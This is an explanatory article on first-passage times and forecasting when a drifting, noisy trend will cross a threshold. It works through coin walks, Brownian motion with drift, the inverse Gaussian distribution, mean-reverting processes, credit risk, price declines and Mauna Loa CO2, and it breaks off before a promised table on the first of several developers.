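# First-passage times and forecasts of when a trend will cross a threshold

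## What is a first-passage time?

A first-passage time is the moment when a fluctuating quantity first reaches a given level. Examples include when a share price first reaches the price at which its owner will sell, and when an insurer's reserve first falls to zero. A forecast of when a trend will first cross a threshold is a forecast of a first-passage time.

A biased coin shows how first-passage times behave. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Each head moves a counter up one step, each tail moves it down one step, and the threshold is ten steps above the start. The counter reaches the threshold with probability one, and it takes 50 tosses on average because the average gain is 0.2 steps per toss. But the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, is about 35 tosses. Half of all walks finish by toss 40, and about 8% still haven't reached the threshold after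 toss 100. Even someone who knows the coin's exact bias can't predict precisely when the counter will arrive.

### Drift, volatility and distance

The *drift*, μ, is the average change of a quantity per unit of time. For the coin it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 steps per toss. The *volatility*, σ, is the standard deviation of the random part of the change over one unit of time, here about 0.98 steps. The *threshold* is the level of interest, and the *distance to the threshold*, a, is how far the quantity still has to rise, here ten steps. The *first-passage time*, T, is the first time the process reaches the threshold. Many authors call it the hitting time. The coin's counter follows a *random walk with drift*, in which each step is a constant average change plus an independent random shock.

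Costs and computing power do not move in unit steps. If the steps and the intervals between them shrink together in the right proportion, the coin walk turns into its continuous version, *Brownian motion with drift*:

X(t) = μt + σW(t)

X(t) is how far the quantity has moved by time t. The term μt is the steady part, and W(t), standard Brownian motion, is the random part. W(t) starts at zero and its path has no jumps. Its changes over separate stretches of time are independent, and its change over a stretch of length t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t. At any fixed time t, X(t) therefore has mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion* (Mazzolo, 2023) writes the first-passage time as T = inf{t > 0 : X(t) = a}, the earliest time at which X equals a. When the drift μ is positive, T follows the inverse Gaussian distribution.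 With the coin's values of μ, σ and a, this distribution has mean 50 and standard deviation 35, the same as in the coin example.

Redner (2022), in *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, distinguishes the probability that a walk is at a given place at time t from the probability that it arrives there for the first time at t, since a walk may arrive, leave and come back. For the coin, the chance that the counter stands at ten or higher after 50 tosses is 56%, but the chance that it has touched ten at some point in those tosses is 64%. A forecaster who calculates only the chance that a quantity will be past the threshold in a given year will therefore understate the chance that it has crossed by then. The quantity may also go back across the threshold. After touching ten, the counter has a two-in-three chance of dropping back to nine at some later toss.

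### Why forecasters use a logarithmic scale

The cost of a technology, the computing power used to train an AI model and many measures of capability tend to change by factors rather than fixed amounts. If a $100 product gets 10% cheaper every year, its price falls by $10 in the first year and $9 in the second. The drift in dollars isn't constant, but the base-ten logarithm of the price falls by 0.046 every year. To forecast when the price will fall to a given level, a forecaster can flip the sign of the logarithm and treat the fall as a rise toward a threshold.

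Growth works the same way when measured on a logarithmic scale. A quantity that quadruples every year gains log₁₀ 4, or about 0.60, orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A threshold a thousand times the present value is at a distance of a = 3, which the drift alone would cover in about five years. Only the ratio matters, so the distance from one to a thousand is the same as from a million to a billion. Shocks also become comparable, because a surprise that doubles the quantity moves the logarithm by the same amount whenever it occurs.

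The drift that matters is the average change in the logarithm, which can differ in sign from the average percentage change. A quantity that alternately rises 50% one year and falls 40% the next has an average change of plus 5% a year, but it loses 10% every two years (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Its logarithmic drift is negative, so a forecaster who relied on the average percentage change would expect it to reach higher thresholds when it is actually drifting away from them.

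### Whether and when

A forecast can address whether a quantity will ever reach a threshold and when it will do so. A quantity can be certain to reach a threshold even though the average time it takes is infinite. The following table compares walks using three different coins, each with the threshold ten steps above the start. The figures follow from the solution in UC Davis' *First Passage of a One-Dimensional Random Walker*, a set of lecture notes on the coin walk.

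| Probability of heads | Chance of ever reaching the threshold | Average number of tosses, among walks that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.4 | 1.7% | 50 |

A fair-coin walk has no drift. It still reaches every level with probability one, but very long waits are common enough that the average wait is infinite. Even for a threshold one step up, the UC Davis notes give about an 8% chance that the walk has not arrived after 100 tosses, and about a 1% chance after 10,000. If someone simulated the walk many times and averaged the waits, the average would keep growing as they added more runs.

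If the coin lands heads with probability 0.4, the walk drifts away from the threshold and has a two-in-three chance of ever getting one step above its start. To climb ten steps, it must do this ten times, and each attempt is independent of the ones before it, so the chance of success is two thirds to the tenth power, or 1.7%. Lancaster University's *Repeated trials and simple random walks* makes this argument for a gambler who takes pounds from her pocket one at a time and plays each until it is lost. The few walks that succeed take 50 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of 35, the same as for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the dates of the successful crossings could not tell the two coins apart.

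Statisticians who use these models in medicine and engineering therefore treat whether the process will reach the threshold as a separate question from when. In *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, Lee and Whitmore (2006) set the first-passage time to infinity when the process never reaches the threshold, and they treat the probability of that outcome as a useful part of the model. Their examples include patients cured by a treatment and marriages that never end in divorce. A full forecast in this form gives the probability that T is finite and the distribution of dates if it is, neither of which a single expected date conveys.

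### Passing noise and accumulating shocks

How wide the distribution of dates is depends heavily on what happens to a shock after it has occurred. In one kind of model, a fixed line governs the quantity and each reading misses the line by a fresh error:

X(t) = μt + ε(t)

If measurement error makes a survey overstate a price this year, that error does not carry over to next year's survey. The errors average out over a long record, and a reading thirty years ahead will typically miss the trend line by no more than a reading one year ahead.

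In a random walk with drift, each value instead builds on the last one:

X(t) = X(t−1) + μ + ε(t)

Here, each shock permanently shifts the level. If an engineer finds a cheaper way to make a component, for example, the saving carries over into every later price. Good and bad shocks partly cancel, but the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of time. After 50 tosses, the coin's counter has an average position of ten and a standard deviation of nearly seven.

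Whether shocks accumulate has a large effect on the crossing date. Suppose readings follow a fixed line with the coin's slope of 0.2, plus independent normal errors with the coin's volatility of 0.98. The first reading at or above the threshold of ten comes at about toss 46 on average, a little before the line itself reaches ten, because a single large positive error can put a reading over the threshold early. The standard deviation of this crossing time is about 3 tosses, compared with 35 when shocks of the same size accumulate.

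A forecaster who draws a straight line through past data and uses the scatter around it as the margin of error is assuming, often without noticing, that shocks are temporary. If shocks accumulate instead, the margin around the crossing date will be far too narrow. The two models also differ in how new data changes the forecast. Suppose the quantity is five steps ahead of its expected path. Under the fixed-line model, the lead is temporary and the expected crossing date hardly moves. Under the random-walk model, the lead is permanent, and with a drift of 0.2 steps per toss it brings the expected date forward by 25 tosses.

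In many real series, the quantity itself wanders and the instrument measuring it is also imperfect. The literature on first-passage times deals mainly with the wandering. Lee and Whitmore's review, for example, excludes growth-curve models in which noise is the only randomness in an individual's path.

### Where the idea came from

Gamblers posed the oldest version of the problem when they asked how likely a player with limited funds is to go broke against a much richer opponent, and how soon. Insurers face the same question about their reserves. In *The Random Walk of a Simple Risk Business*, Seal considers a roulette casino that accepts one-unit bets on single numbers, pays 36 units on a win and holds 3,000 units in reserve. The drift is 1/37 of a unit per bet in the casino's favour, and its chance of ever being ruined is a little under 1%. Louis Bachelier's 1900 thesis on speculation dealt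 with the time at which a price first reaches a given level.

The version with drift came from physics. In the early twentieth century, Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft tried to measure the charge of the electron by timing tiny charged particles as they fell or rose through a fixed distance. Gravity and the electric field moved the particles steadily, but collisions with air molecules also knocked them about, so repeated timings differed. Erwin Schrödinger and Marian Smoluchowski each worked out the distribution of these times in 1915. *The Inverse Gaussian Distribution* (Marshall and Olkin, 2007) traces its later appearances in studies of population growth, an early application to clinical trials, and the work of the statistician Abraham Wald.

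During the Second World War, Wald developed a way to judge a large batch of manufactured goods from a sample without fixing the sample size in advance. Seal describes the procedure as a walk between two barriers. Each sound item moves the count one step to the right, each defective item moves it several steps to the left, and the inspector accepts or rejects the batch depending on which barrier the count reaches. The number of items the inspector has to examine is a first-passage time. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, Wald's test for deciding between two simple hypotheses needs considerably fewer observations on average than the best fixed-sample-size test with the same error rates.

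The statistician Maurice Tweedie proposed the name "inverse Gaussian", but sources disagree about when. Koziol, in *Introduction*, gives 1947, while *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a cosmology paper that uses the distribution, gives 1956. Tweedie used the name in the title of a 1957 paper, *Statistical Properties of Inverse Gaussian Distributions. I*. A Gaussian (normal) distribution describes where a drifting particle is at a fixed time, and the inverse Gaussian describes when it first reaches a fixed place. Despite the name, the inverse Gaussian is not the distribution of the reciprocal of a normal variable.

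Later in the century researchers applied the model to machine failure and patient survival. The process represents a component's strength or a patient's health, and the threshold is the level at which the component breaks or the patient dies. Lee and Whitmore also cite a 1972 study by Tony Lancaster of industrial strikes, in which the process is the gap between the positions of management and labour, and the strike ends when the gap first reaches zero. They note that in most such applications nobody can observe the process itself. Investigators must infer its path from records of deaths, breakdowns or settlements. A forecaster of costs or computing power, by contrast, has a record of the path so far and must predict a crossing that has not yet happened.

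## Why does a process with positive drift reach every threshold?

If the drift is positive and constant, the quantity reaches any threshold with probability one. The proof uses the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws from the same distribution approaches that distribution's mean. In a random walk with drift, the average of the first t steps is X(t)/t, so X(t)/t tends to the drift μ with probability one.

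Since X(t)/t tends to μ, there is some time N after which this ratio stays above μ/2, which means X(t) stays above μt/2. Once t has also passed 2a/μ, μt/2 is greater than a, so the quantity has passed the threshold. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, with a threshold ten steps up, 2a/μ is 100 tosses, so the counter reaches ten by toss 100 or by N, whichever is later.

N varies from walk to walk. It is finite with probability one, but no fixed number of tosses is large enough for every walk, so the proof shows that the walk will cross the threshold but not when. The proof works for any step distribution with a positive mean, as long as the steps are independent and the distribution stays the same. *Left-continuous random walk on ℤ and the parity of its hitting times* (2024) uses the same law to prove that a walk with positive drift has some chance of never falling below its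 starting point.

### Drift outgrows noise

The total drift eventually exceeds the accumulated noise because it grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time. For the 0.6 coin, the two are equal after (σ/μ)² = 24 tosses.

| Tosses | Average position | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 80 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
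| 10,000 | 2,000 | 98 | 20 |

After 25 tosses, about 15% of walks are below their starting point. After 400 tosses, fewer than one in 10,000 are.

A standard deviation describes the spread at a single moment, but a large shock could undo the trend at any of infinitely many moments. The law of the iterated logarithm is a theorem that covers all of these moments together. It implies that the largest excursions of standard Brownian motion grow like √(2t ln ln t), which is only slightly faster than √t. With the coin's volatility, that is about 206 steps at t = 10,000, when the drift has contributed 2,000 steps.

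### Drift away from the threshold

If the drift is negative, X(t)/t tends to a negative number, and the quantity eventually falls away from the threshold for good. It can cross only if favourable shocks outweigh the drift before then. The probability of this can be calculated using a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's total winnings in a fair game are an example. *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift* (2018) describes a martingale as a random process with a drift of zero.

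If a coin lands heads with probability 0.4, a counter that rises by 1 on heads and falls by 1 on tails loses 0.2 steps per toss on average, so it is not a martingale. But 1.5 raised to the power of the counter is a martingale. A head multiplies this number by 1.5 and a tail divides it by 1.5, so the average factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 1. Lorig (2026), in *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes*, shows that for a coin with probability p of heads, the base is (1 − p)/p.

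A martingale's average stays the same if the process stops under a rule that depends only on the steps so far. Suppose the walk stops when the counter reaches either ten or some level far below zero. The martingale starts at 1, so its average when the walk stops must also be 1. At ten it equals 1.5¹⁰, or 57.7, and far below zero it is almost zero. The probability P of stopping at ten must therefore satisfy 57.7 × P ≈ 1. As the lower level moves further down, P tends to exactly (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.73%, which matches the earlier figure of 1.7%. P is already 1.70% when the lower level is only ten steps below the start, because walks that fall that far hardly ever go on to reach ten.

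For Brownian motion with drift, the corresponding tool is the *exponential martingale*:

M(t) = exp(θX(t) − (θμ + θ²σ²/2)t)

This is a martingale for any fixed number θ, because the term in t exactly offsets the average growth of exp(θX(t)). Setting θ = −2μ/σ² makes the bracket zero, so that t drops out. When μ is negative, this leaves:

M(t) = exp(2|μ|X(t)/σ²)

M starts at 1. It equals exp(2|μ|a/σ²) when the quantity reaches the threshold, and it tends to zero on paths that never get there. Before the crossing it never exceeds its value at the threshold, and this bound guarantees that the average is still 1 in the limit of infinite time. The probability of ever crossing, multiplied by exp(2|μ|a/σ²), must therefore equal 1:

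P(T is finite) = exp(−2|μ|a/σ²)

Molini, Talkner and colleagues (2010), in *First passage time statistics of Brownian motion*, obtain the same formula by a different method. They place an imaginary mirror-image source on the far side of the threshold so that the two solutions cancel at the threshold. They study resources that may run out, such as the water stored in mountain snow.

With the coin's values of μ, σ and a, the formula gives 1.6%, close to the coin's exact probability of 1.7%. The probability shrinks exponentially with distance, so a coin that lands heads 40% of the time has only a 0.03% chance of ever reaching 20 steps. Higher volatility raises the probability, because a process drifting away from the threshold needs large shocks to cross it. Doubling σ raises the formula's result from 1.6% to 35%. A very small negative drift makes little difference when the threshold is nearby.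 A coin that lands heads 49% of the time has a 67% chance of reaching ten steps, and at 49.9% the chance is 96%. This matters when a record is too short to show whether the drift is positive or negative.

The same formula gives the chance of a setback when the drift is positive. With the 0.6 coin, the walk has a 1.7% chance of ever falling ten steps below its start.

### No drift

When the drift is zero, the law of large numbers implies only that X(t)/t tends to zero, which doesn't settle whether the quantity crosses. But a fair coin's counter is a martingale, so its average final position must equal its start if the walk stops either ten steps above the start or b steps below it. If P is the chance of reaching ten first, then 10P = b(1 − P), which gives P = b/(b + 10). This chance is 90% if b is 90, 99% if b is 990, and 100% if there is no lower limit.

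A second martingale gives the average wait. Each toss of a fair coin adds one, on average, to the square of the counter, so the square minus the number of tosses is a martingale. The walk therefore stops after 10b tosses on average. That is 900 tosses when b is 90 and 9,900 when b is 990, and it grows without limit as b does. The last few percentage points of the probability of reaching the threshold come from walks that fall very far and take very long to return, and these walks make the mean wait infinite. Lorig proves that the mean wait is also infinite for driftless Brownian motion to reach any level other than its starting point.

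Most walks arrive much sooner, and half reach ten by about toss 220. The distribution of arrival times follows from the *reflection principle*. For every path that touches the threshold and ends above it at time t, there is an equally likely mirror-image path that touches the threshold and ends below it. The chance of having touched the threshold by time t is therefore twice the chance of being above it at time t. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the standard deviation is 100 steps and the chance of being at least ten steps up is about 46%, so about 92% of walks have reached ten and 8% have not. Cutting that remaining share by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many tosses, so 0.8% of walks have still not reached ten after a million.

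### Three classes of credit risk

*Three-level qualitative classification of financial risks under varying conditions* (Bouthelier-Madre and Escudero, 2025) uses these three cases to classify borrowers. In its model, a firm defaults when the value of its assets first falls to a barrier that represents its debts. The level of risk depends on the drift in the logarithm of the ratio of assets to barrier. If the drift is downward, default is certain, the mean wait is finite, and the risk is high. If there is no drift, default is still certain but the mean wait is infinite, and the risk is medium. If the drift is upward, the firm may never default, and the risk is low.

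These classes depend on the direction of the drift, not its size, so they can be a poor guide for a lender with a deadline. Suppose a firm is worth twice its barrier, and its value grows by 5% a year on average with a volatility of 30%. The logarithm of its value then rises by only 0.5% a year (5% minus half the square of 30%). If its debts grow by 1% a year, the firm drifts toward default at 0.5% a year and is in the high-risk class, but the mean wait for default is about 139 years. If its debts don't grow, it drifts away from default at the same rate and is in the low-risk class, but it still has a 93% chance of defaulting eventually. The chance of default within 20 years is 63% in the high-risk case and 58% in the low-risk one.

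Bouthelier-Madre and Escudero point out that even if default is certain to happen eventually, it may come after the debt falls due. Their classification assumes that the firm keeps refinancing its debts indefinitely, or that the debts fall due only in the distant future.

### Certain crossings that take 100,000 years

A process can be certain to reach every level even when a force constantly pulls it back. The standard example is the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, which economists use to model interest rates:

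dX = −κX dt + σ dW

X is the distance from a long-run average. The term −κX pulls X back toward zero, and the pull is stronger the further X is from zero. The *relaxation time*, 1/κ, is how long the pull alone would take to shrink a deviation to 37% of its size. Over a long period, the process varies around its average with standard deviation s = σ/√(2κ).

This process has no trend, but it reaches every level almost surely. After a few relaxation times it has largely forgotten where it was, so each such stretch is close to a fresh, independent attempt at the threshold. Even if each attempt has only a tiny chance of success, the probability that all of them fail tends to zero. Martin, Kearney and Craster (2018), in *Long- and short-time asymptotics of the first-passage time*, give general conditions under which a process is sure to cross in this way, and their results include an approximation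 for the mean wait when the threshold is far above the average:

mean wait ≈ √(2π) × (s/a) × exp(a²/2s²) relaxation times

The exponential term dominates. The table gives mean waits for a process that starts at its long-run average, calculated from the exact formula in *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms* (2017).

| Threshold, in long-run standard deviations above average | Mean wait, in relaxation times |
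|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 87 |
| 4 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 141,000 |
| 6 | 28 million |

Suppose an interest rate follows this model with an average of 3%, a long-run standard deviation of one percentage point and a relaxation time of one year. It will reach 8% with probability one, but the mean wait is about 141,000 years. The model would almost certainly stop applying long before then.

Even a long simulation can miss such a crossing. In *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms*, a direct simulation lasting a million relaxation times gave no useful information about events much rarer than one in a million relaxation times. With the same amount of computing, an algorithm that repeatedly copies the most promising paths accurately estimated waits of around 10¹³ relaxation times.

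With positive drift, the mean wait is a/μ, so doubling the distance to the threshold doubles the mean wait. For the mean-reverting process, however, moving the threshold from five standard deviations to ten raises the mean wait from about 10⁵ relaxation times to about 10²¹. Martin and colleagues explain that when the threshold is far away, this process's waiting time is approximately exponential, a distribution in which the time already spent waiting does not affect the time remaining. If the interest rate has not reached 8% after 100,000 years, the expected remaining wait is still about 141,000 years.

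A forecast that something will happen eventually is therefore almost useless for making decisions unless it includes a time scale. The interest rate in the example is certain to reach 8% eventually, but has only a roughly 0.04% chance of doing so in the next 50 years.

### When the drift changes

The proof for positive drift also assumes that the drift stays constant. If the drift fades while the shocks continue at full strength, the crossing is still certain, but the mean wait may become infinite. Bouthelier-Madre and Escudero proved that the dividing line between a finite and an infinite mean is where the drift's total contribution grows at the same rate as the noise. If that total never exceeds σ√t, the mean wait is infinite, as it is with no drift. *Recurrence and transience of random walks with drift ρxᵅ/tᵝ* (2026) covers a more general case, in which the drift depends on both the walk's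 position and the time elapsed.

If the shocks fade along with the drift, the crossing may no longer be certain. Molini and colleagues show that when the drift and the variance of the shocks change in proportion, the process behaves like one with constant drift running on a different clock. The crossing is certain only if the time on that clock grows without limit. Suppose that a quantity is quadrupling every year, and that its drift and the variance of its shocks both halve every year from now on. The new clock will advance by only 1.44 years in total, and the drift will raise the quantity about sevenfold (0.87 orders of magnitude). A threshold a thousand times the present value, which the original trend would have reached in about five years, will be crossed only if the shocks are exceptionally favourable. A ceiling on growth, or an event that ends the process early, can also prevent the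 crossing.

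## How uncertain is the date when the drift is known?

Suppose a forecaster knows that the natural logarithm of a product's price falls by 0.10 a year on average, with a volatility of 0.15. These values are similar to those in the price record of solar panels. A buyer will switch to the product once it costs a third of today's price, so the distance to the threshold is a = ln 3, or about 1.10. The price takes 11.0 years on average to reach the threshold, but there is a 5% chance that it takes less than 4.9 years and a 5% chance that it takes more than 20.5.

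### Deriving the distribution

The derivation starts with a process that has no drift. By the reflection principle, the chance that such a process has touched the threshold by time t is twice the chance that it is above the threshold at t. Differentiating with respect to t gives the density of the first-passage time:

f₀(t) = a / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−a²/(2σ²t))

Adding a drift doesn't change which paths are possible over a finite period, only how likely each one is. To find out by how much, divide the period into short steps of length d. With drift, the change x over one step is normal with mean μd and variance σ²d. Without drift, the mean is zero and the variance is the same. The ratio of the two normal densities is exp(μx/σ² − μ²d/(2σ²)). Multiplying these ratios over all the steps adds up the changes, so the ratio for a whole path is:

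exp(μX(t)/σ² − μ²t/(2σ²))

This depends on where the path ends but not on how it got there. All paths that first cross at time t are at a at that moment, so the drift multiplies the likelihood of each by the same factor, exp(μa/σ² − μ²t/(2σ²)). Multiplying f₀ by this factor and collecting terms gives the inverse Gaussian density:

f(t) = a / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(a − μt)²/(2σ²t))

*Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (Lee, 2026) describes the same distribution by its mean, a/μ, and a shape parameter, a²/σ². The dates cluster more tightly when the shape parameter is larger relative to the mean.

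Integrating the density from zero to t gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the process has crossed by time t:

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((μt − a)/(σ√t)) + exp(2μa/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + a)/(σ√t))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term is the chance that the process is past the threshold at time t, and the second is the chance that it has crossed and fallen back by then.

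For the price, the formula gives a 42% + 8% = 50% chance of touching the buyer's level by year ten. The chance that the price is below that level in year ten is only 42%, because about one in six of the paths that have crossed by then are back above it. The 50% figure applies to a buyer who signs a long-term contract on the first day the price is low enough, and the 42% figure applies to one who must buy in year ten.

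These figures assume the buyer watches the price continuously. If the buyer checks only once a year, they will miss some brief dips, and the first reading below the level will come about a year later on average.

### The mean and the variance

The mean and variance of T are easiest to calculate from its *Laplace transform*, the average value of exp(−hT) for a positive number h. If h is an interest rate, the transform is today's value of £1 paid at the moment of crossing.

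The transform follows from the exponential martingale, exp(θX(t) − (θμ + θ²σ²/2)t). Choose the positive value of θ that makes the bracket equal to h:

θ = (√(μ² + 2hσ²) − μ)/σ²

The martingale starts at 1 and stays between zero and exp(θa) until the crossing, so its average at the crossing is also 1. At that moment X equals a, which means that the average of exp(θa − hT) is 1. Dividing by exp(θa) gives:

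E[exp(−hT)] = exp(−θa) = exp((a/σ²)(μ − √(μ² + 2hσ²)))

The logarithm of this transform is −aθ. Its first derivative at h = 0 is minus the mean of T, and its second derivative there is the variance. Differentiating θ once gives 1/√(μ² + 2hσ²), which is 1/μ at h = 0. Differentiating again gives −σ²/(μ² + 2hσ²)^(3/2), or −σ²/μ³. Therefore:

mean of T = a/μ

variance of T = aσ²/μ³

The mean of T, a/μ, is the time the drift alone would take to cover the distance. By then, the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of σ√(a/μ). The drift takes a time x/μ to make up a shortfall of x, so dividing this standard deviation by μ converts it to time. The result, σ√(a/μ)/μ, is exactly the standard deviation of T. In the price example, the accumulated shocks after 11 years have a standard deviation of about 0.50 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.6 in price. At a drift of 0.10 a year, the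 standard deviation of the crossing date is 5.0 years.

The transform also gives the present value of a payment due at the crossing. At an interest rate of 5%, £1 payable when the price reaches the buyer's level is worth 59.4p today. If the crossing were certain to come at 11.0 years, it would be worth 57.7p. The uncertainty raises the value because an early crossing adds more to it than an equally late one takes away.

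### Why the distribution leans late

The most likely crossing date for the price is 8.1 years from now, the median is 10.0 years and the mean is 11.0. The 5th percentile is about six years before the mean, and the 95th percentile is more than nine years after it. The price has a 59% chance of crossing by the mean date, so a forecaster who gives the mean as the even-odds date puts that date about a year too late.

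The asymmetry arises because time is distance divided by speed. If the shocks raise the average fall from 0.10 to 0.15 a year, the price reaches the threshold after 7.3 years, which is 3.7 years earlier. If they lower it by the same amount, to 0.05, the price takes 22 years, which is 11 years later.

A forecaster who uses the average percentage change instead of the logarithmic drift will get the wrong date. *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (Paroissin, 2024) applies the inverse Gaussian distribution to the date when an oil well's output first falls to a given level. In one of the paper's models, average output declines at a constant proportional rate, but the logarithm of output falls faster, by an extra σ²/2 per unit of time. For the price, the correction is small. If the average price fell at a rate of 0.10 a year, the logarithm of the price would fall by 0.111 a year,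 and the mean crossing time would be 9.9 years instead of 11.0.

For a volatile well, the correction can matter more than the decline rate. Paroissin illustrates the model with an initial output of 380, a threshold of 100, a decline rate of 0.0003 and a variance of 0.01 per unit of time. With a constant proportional decline, average output would take about 4,450 time units to fall to 100, but the mean first-passage time is only about 252. A few wells with extremely high output keep the average above the threshold long after most wells have dropped below it.

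The exact formula also requires the drift to be constant. If the decline slows over time, as engineers often assume for oil wells, Paroissin has to approximate the density numerically. At every date, the well is at least as likely to still be above the threshold as it would be under a constant decline, so the mean crossing time for a constant decline is a lower bound.

### Near and distant thresholds

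Dividing the standard deviation of T by its mean gives the *relative spread*:

relative spread = σ/√(aμ)

The further away the threshold, the smaller the relative spread. The table shows this for the price, with the same drift and volatility throughout.

| Price must fall to | Mean wait (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 6.9 | 3.9 | 57% |
| a third | 11.0 | 5.0 | 45% |
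| a tenth | 23.0 | 7.2 | 31% |
| a hundredth | 46.1 | 10.2 | 22% |

The expected wait to reach a hundredth is twice the wait to reach a tenth, but its standard deviation is only 1.4 times as large. So although the uncertainty in years grows for more distant crossings, it shrinks as a proportion of the wait. This holds only when the drift is known, because an error in an estimated drift shifts distant dates the most.

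The improvement comes from averaging. The price path has no jumps, so to fall to a hundredth of its starting value it must first fall to a tenth and then fall by another factor of ten. Each stage starts afresh, so the two waiting times are independent and have the same distribution. Their means and variances add, so the mean grows in proportion to the number of stages, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

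By the central limit theorem, a sum of many such waits is close to normal, so the distribution of T approaches a normal curve as the threshold moves away. For a fall to a third, a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation is still a poor approximation. It gives a 5% to 95% range of 2.8 to 19.2 years, while the true range is 4.9 to 20.5. For a fall to a hundredth, the normal curve gives 29 to 63 years and the true range is 31 to 64. The distribution is still slightly skewed toward later dates. The gap between the median and the mean settles at about σ²/(2μ²), which is 1.1 years here, but it becomes a smaller fraction of the wait as the threshold moves away.

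### The late tail is not heavy

The inverse Gaussian is skewed toward late crossings, but its tail is heavy only when there is no drift. In that case, the factor t^(−3/2) in its density makes the chance of a very late crossing fall off like a power of time. Drift adds the factor exp(−μ²t/(2σ²)), which eventually shrinks much faster than any power of t.

In the price example, this factor falls to 37% of its value every 4.5 years. The chance that the price has not fallen to a third of today's level is 5.6% after 20 years, 0.5% after 30 and 0.04% after 40. If the logarithm of the price had the same volatility but no drift, the chance would still be 9% after 4,000 years.

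Lee finds the same change in a model of particles that drift toward a flat wall while random motion carries them sideways. The longer a particle takes to reach the wall, the further sideways it is likely to stray, so where it lands depends on the first-passage time. With any positive drift, the probability of landing very far to the side falls exponentially with distance. As the drift goes to zero, the distribution of landing places approaches a Cauchy distribution, which has a power-law tail and infinite variance.

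A weak drift can look like no drift for a long time. If the log price fell by 0.01 a year instead of 0.10, the exponential factor would take 450 years to fall to 37%. The mean wait would be 110 years and the median 56. The tail would still be exponential, but no one could detect that from a century of data.

### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

Some series have so little noise that a forecaster can predict the crossing date to within about a year. One is the concentration of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii. It rises by fairly similar amounts each year, so parts per million (ppm) is a simpler scale for it than a logarithmic one. In *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, from NOAA, the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, the yearly growth figures for 2015 to 2024 have a mean of 2.64 ppm and a standard deviation of 0.55 ppm. NOAA puts the measurement uncertainty at 0.11 ppm, which would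 explain only about 4% of that variance, so most of the scatter is real. According to *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues, it comes mainly from El Niño and La Niña, climate cycles in the Pacific that weaken or strengthen the natural absorption of carbon.

The 2025 annual mean for carbon dioxide was 427.0 ppm, so a threshold of 450 ppm is 23 ppm away. The formulas give a mean wait of 8.7 years and a standard deviation of 0.6 years, a relative spread of 7%. The price has a similar mean wait but a relative spread of 45%, mainly because its ratio of volatility to drift is 1.5, compared with 0.21 for carbon dioxide.

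The forecast is best stated as a probability for each year, because each year has only one annual mean. If the growth of 2015 to 2024 continues, the first annual mean above 450 ppm has an 11% chance of coming in 2033, a 56% chance in 2034 and a 30% chance in 2035. One unusual year barely changes these probabilities. The UK's Met Office forecasts a rise of 3.51 ppm in 2027, to 432.2 ppm, according to Haberler's *Met Office 2027'de karbon emisyonu konsantrasyonunun 3,51 ppm artabileceğini öngördü* (2026). That rise is larger than usual because a strong El Niño is weakening natural carbon sinks. Two years of average growth from 2025 would give almost the same level, 432.3 ppm, so the most likely crossing year would still be 2034.

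A *hindcast*, a forecast that uses only the data available at an earlier date, can test the same method. In NOAA (2024), the annual mean concentration was 377.7 ppm in 2004, and growth over the previous ten years averaged 1.87 ppm a year. The most likely year for passing 400 ppm would have been 2016, and the annual mean passed it in 2015. A hindcast from 2014 for 420 ppm does worse. It makes 2024 and 2025 about equally likely and gives only a 2% chance of a crossing by 2023, the year it happened.

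Both hindcasts gave dates that were too late because the drift had increased. Betts and colleagues report average rises of 1.55 ppm a year in the 1990s, 1.91 in the 2000s, 2.41 in the 2010s and 2.61 from 2020 to 2025. The dates were off by a year or two, which is close for a forecast made about ten years ahead, but the 2014 hindcast was far too confident. The probabilities for 450 ppm also assume that the drift stays constant. If growth averaged 2.9 ppm a year instead of 2.64, the expected crossing year would be 2033.

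Forecasts one year ahead can account for El Niño, but they sometimes miss. In eight of the ten years from 2016 to 2025, the observed rise in CO2 was within the Met Office's original forecast range, about 0.55 ppm either side of the central forecast. It was above the range in 2023 and 2024. The larger miss was in 2024, when the rise exceeded the central forecast by 0.74 ppm, or between three and four months of average growth.

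The crossing date also depends on whether the forecaster uses the monthly or the annual mean of carbon dioxide. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (2025) reports that the monthly mean first passed 430 ppm in May 2025, reaching 430.2 ppm. Plants in the northern hemisphere absorb carbon dioxide over the summer, and by September the monthly mean had fallen to 424.1 ppm. It rose to 432.0 ppm in May 2026, as UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports, but NOAA's *Trends in CO2* shows it below 430 ppm again by July. On the Met Office's figures, the annual mean will first pass 430 ppm in 2027, two years after the monthly mean did. The annual mean has risen every year since the record's first full year, 1959, so it has never fallen back below a level after passing it.

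### The first of several developers

Some forecasts concern when the first of several developers will reach the threshold, rather than when a particular one will. Suppose n developers each have a product whose price follows the model above, with the same starting price but independent shocks. The chance that none of them has crossed by time t is the chance that a single developer has not, raised to the nth power. The table gives the date of the first crossing.

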